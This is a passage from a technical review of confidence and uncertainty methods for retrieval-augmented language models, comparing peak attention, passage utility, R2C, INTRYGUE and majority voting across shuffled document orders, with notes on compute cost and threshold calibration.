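Their own method, passage utility, scores each passage and takes the highest score, as peak attention does. But the scores come from a small model trained to predict whether the language model would answer correctly from that passage alone and whether the passage would support the answer. Passage utility did especially well on questions about things that don't exist, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.82, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for p(true).

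The small model needs training for each language model and type of question. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata didn't test multi-hop questions, and they suspect that taking the maximum may be too simple for them. Because the method scores passages one at a time, it gives every shuffle of the same documents the same score. So it can help decide whether to accept an answer, but it can't help choose between the answers from two shuffles.

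### Agreement across document orders

Sampling can fail to reveal that an answer depends on the order of the documents. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) asked six open models 920 yes-or-no health questions. Each prompt contained one web page that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. Reversing the order of the pages changed 18.6% of answers on average, with a range of 11.4% to 25.2% across models. All six models were more accurate when the correct page came first.

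One question was whether exercise can lower cholesterol. Qwen3-8B gave "yes" a probability that rounded to 1.000 with the correct page first and to 0.000 with the pages reversed. Repeated sampling from either prompt alone would almost certainly have produced the same answer every time, so only reversing the pages reveals that the answer depends on their order.

The published averages can also be used to estimate how much reversing the page order would help a user. Accuracy was 82.5% with the correct page first and 71.4% with it second. On a yes-or-no question, if the answer changes, exactly one of the two answers is right, so about 68% of questions were right in both orders and 14% were wrong in both. A user who accepted only unchanged answers would keep 81% of them, and 83% of those would be right, up from 77% for a random order. The user would still accept most of the wrong answers, because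 they don't depend on the order.

*Stable-RAG* checks for agreement across document orders before the model writes anything. It runs the model on all 120 orders of five documents and records the hidden state for each, the final-layer vector for the last prompt token. It then groups similar hidden states and has the model write one answer per group. In a test on 10,000 questions, these answers matched those from the other orders in the group fairly well, with an F1 score of 83.9% for Llama 3 8B and 87.6% for Qwen3-8B. The model writes far fewer answers, but it still has to process the prompt in all 120 orders.

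The share of orders in the largest group would be a natural confidence score. The researchers instead use the groups to train the model to prefer right answers in every order, and to reply "I don't know" if the documents don't contain the answer and the model is wrong in every order. After this training, shuffling the documents lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions only from 48.1% to 47.2%. Choosing between orders by peak attention would therefore have much less room to improve accuracy.

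### Varying the searches and the reasoning

Shuffling a question's documents doesn't change which documents are included, so agreement between shuffles can't reveal that the retriever missed a relevant one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026) addresses this with R2C, a method designed for systems that alternate between reasoning and searching until they reach an answer.

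After the system gives its normal answer, R2C produces further runs, each with one random change. R2C may reword a search query, prompt the model to treat what it has found so far as unhelpful, or have the model check the final answer against a summary of the documents. The system then continues from that change, often with different searches and documents. The confidence score is the share of these runs that end in the original answer.

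In tests with Qwen2.5 7B, five such systems and three datasets, R2C had an average AUROC of 0.82 with ten runs, compared with 0.77 for p(true), 0.74 for ordinary sampling from the start, and 0.49 for predictive entropy, which is based on the probabilities of sampled answers. On MuSiQue, R2C averaged 0.81 and ordinary sampling 0.73. Three R2C runs did about as well as ten ordinary samples while generating about 700 tokens instead of 1,700.

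R2C needs only the text of the answers. Soudani and colleagues also ran it on GPT-4o mini, where they couldn't compute p(true) because they had no access to token probabilities. R2C's average AUROC on that model was 0.83, compared with 0.73 for ordinary sampling.

These figures don't indicate how R2C would compare with peak attention on Huang and colleagues' prompts. The systems had to find their own documents in Wikipedia and got only 10% to 17% of the MuSiQue questions right. The AUROCs also compare answers to different questions, so they partly reflect which questions are easy.

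### Confident errors and uncertain right answers

Retrieved text can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* sets out five conditions, or axioms, for how uncertainty should change when a model receives documents that are accurate and don't contradict each other:

| Answer after adding documents | Documents | Uncertainty should |
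|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | support it | fall |
| Unchanged | contradict it | rise |
| Changed | support the new answer and contradict the old one | fall |
| Changed | support the old answer and contradict the new one | rise |
| Unchanged | are irrelevant | stay about the same |

None of the methods tested on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B met all five conditions. They mostly failed the conditions that require uncertainty to rise. For example, when retrieved text changed Llama 2's answer from right to wrong, average semantic entropy fell from 4.15 to 3.55. An irrelevant document also lowered one measure of how much Mistral's sampled answers differed, from 0.68 without documents to 0.03, about the same as with a relevant document (0.04).

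Using a separate model to check whether the documents supported the answer improved the scores, in one case raising AUROC from 0.62 to 0.72. The same check could complement peak attention, which doesn't depend on whether the top document supports the answer.

Right answers can also look too uncertain. *INTRYGUE* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) traces this to induction heads, which are attention heads that copy text. When a token has occurred earlier in the prompt, an induction head attends to the token that followed it. After "Poh", it would attend to "amba" in document 3 and make "amba" more probable. According to the paper, this copying also activates "entropy neurons" in the last layer, which flatten the probabilities and so raise entropy even though the model is copying the right name.

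The evidence for this account is mixed. Disabling the copying heads reduced the activity of the entropy neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, as the account predicts. But it also raised entropy sharply, so copying makes the model more certain overall. The paper is inconsistent about what happened when the researchers disabled the neurons themselves. According to the text, entropy rose, which would contradict the account, but the label on the plot implies that it fell.

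Their method, INTRYGUE, multiplies entropy by a "sink rate", the highest average attention that the answer's tokens give to any single token in a copying head. A head with nothing to copy tends to concentrate its attention on a token such as a punctuation mark, so a high sink rate suggests that the answer didn't come from the documents. A high sink rate, which is a peak over tokens, is associated with wrong answers, whereas a high peak over documents was associated with right ones in Huang and colleagues' tests.

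Adding the sink rate helped more with long answers than with short ones. On long answers to search queries, INTRYGUE's AUROC was 0.72 to 0.77, against 0.62 to 0.65 for an entropy score adjusted for length. On CoQA, a dataset of short answers about a supplied passage, INTRYGUE averaged 0.80 over six models and the entropy score averaged 0.79. RAUQ, which combines token probabilities with attention to the preceding token, scored only 0.35 to 0.45 on CoQA, which is worse than chance. MuSiQue answers are short too, so entropy may already provide much of the information an attention score could add there.

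Sometimes every confidence signal fails. She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, tested such signals on three sets of medical questions. They measured Qwen2.5 32B's confidence in answers given without documents, to see whether it could indicate when to retrieve them. The difference between the probabilities of the model's top two options had an AUROC of 0.78 on licensing exam questions and 0.89 on a broader set. On MedXpertQA, which has specialist questions with ten options each, the AUROC was 0.51, about chance. Retrieval helped most on that set, raising accuracy from 14.8% to 26.0%.

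On 200 of the specialist questions, three signals based on token probabilities and the model's own stated confidence all had an AUROC of about 0.39. Agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.52, because the model often repeated the same wrong answer. With only about 30 right answers in the sample, the standard error is roughly 0.06, so the low values are weak evidence that higher confidence makes an answer more likely to be wrong. None of the signals was useful, and five methods of correcting the scores didn't help. Stated confidence did little better in five much larger models, with AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.61.

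Misleading documents can cause the same failure on questions a model would otherwise get right. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) had a language model rewrite supporting passages to contain plausible errors. Given these passages, three models often answered wrongly in nearly all of 15 samples, and their uncertainty stayed low. When Han and colleagues supplied only the incorrect health page, confidence had an average AUROC of 0.48. A better signal would be most useful in such cases, but a misleading document can also have the highest attention peak.

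### When the vote and the highest peak disagree

The selection rule that Huang and colleagues tested requires an answer from every document order, so anyone who follows it also has all the answers needed for a majority vote. Here is an invented example with five shuffles of the Namibia question:

| Shuffle | Answer | Peak attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nujoma | 1.9 |
| 2 | Pohamba | 2.0 |
| 3 | Pohamba | 1.7 |
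| 4 | Nujoma | **2.4** |
| 5 | Pohamba | 1.8 |

Choosing the answer with the highest peak gives "Nujoma", which is wrong, while the vote gives "Pohamba" by three to two. If the two names were swapped, the highest peak would give the right answer and the vote would give the wrong one.

A compromise is to weight each vote by its peak. "Pohamba" then wins by 5.5 to 4.3. The peaks are fairly similar, so the weights make little difference unless the user exaggerates the differences between them. Raising each peak to the fifth power, for instance, makes "Nujoma" win by 104 to 65. The user would need answers already marked right or wrong to choose how much to exaggerate.

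The vote needs no extra runs, so it is the baseline the rule should beat. The rule's 33.7% accuracy on MuSiQue would be more impressive if a vote over the same answers reached 29% than if it reached 33%.

Either result is plausible. A right answer can win with only 8 of 20 votes if the wrong answers split 6, 4 and 2. But a model that gets most questions wrong may often favour one wrong answer, and then the vote discards the right answers it gives in a few orders. Peak attention could help on those questions.

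Only questions where the two methods choose different answers affect this comparison. Suppose they differ on 400 of the 2,417 MuSiQue questions, and the highest peak is right on 90 of those, the vote on 60 and neither on 250. The highest peak would be ahead by 30 questions, or 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.5 points.

The most informative test of whether peak attention helps in deciding which answers to accept would use questions on which all 20 runs agree. The vote gives all of these answers the same confidence, although some are wrong. If the correct answers had higher peaks, peak attention would add information that counting answers cannot provide. The test could also check whether peaks still separate right from wrong answers among those with similar token probabilities.

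### Access, cost and calibration

Measuring peak attention requires the model's attention weights, but closed services generally return only text and sometimes token probabilities. The filter against planted passages worked for GPT-4o with Mistral's attention weights, but a peak taken from those weights would measure Mistral's attention to the documents, and Mistral might have given a different answer.

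Open models don't automatically provide the attention weights either. Fast attention kernels, the low-level programs that most systems use to run these models, compute attention in small blocks and never store the full set of weights. For a 4,000-token prompt, Qwen2.5 7B's full set would have about 12.5 billion entries, or 25 gigabytes at two bytes each. Peak attention needs only the few million weights that belong to the answer's tokens, and an engineer can use the queries and keys to recompute those separately. This takes little computation but requires changing the software that runs the model.

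Shuffles also take more computation than samples. Ten samples from one prompt can share the work of processing it. Reordering the documents changes which text each one can attend to under the causal mask, so the model has to process almost the whole prompt again. With a 4,000-token prompt, 20 orders require about 80,000 input tokens for an answer of a few words. Running them in parallel may keep the delay short, but it doesn't reduce the total computation.

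Using a single run avoids repeated runs but requires a threshold for peak attention. The user has to fit that threshold to one model and one prompt format, since both affect the score. A new template or a retriever that returns longer passages could make the threshold useless.

Han and colleagues tested a threshold by choosing it on one part of their data and applying it unchanged to the rest. For Llama 3.1 8B with the incorrect page first, a threshold meant to accept the most confident 25% of answers accepted 31% of the new ones. A similar test of peak attention should keep all shuffles of a question in the same part of the data. Otherwise, the threshold will be tested on questions that were also used to choose it, which will give it an unfair advantage.

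The new data should also include the hardest questions the system will face. A user who had tested She and colleagues' signals only on licensing exams would have trusted them on specialist questions, where they were useless. If 70% of accepted answers are right, measuring that rate with a standard error of 3 points takes about 230 accepted answers. A threshold that accepts a quarter of all answers would therefore require over 900 marked answers. A change of model or prompt format would require a new set.
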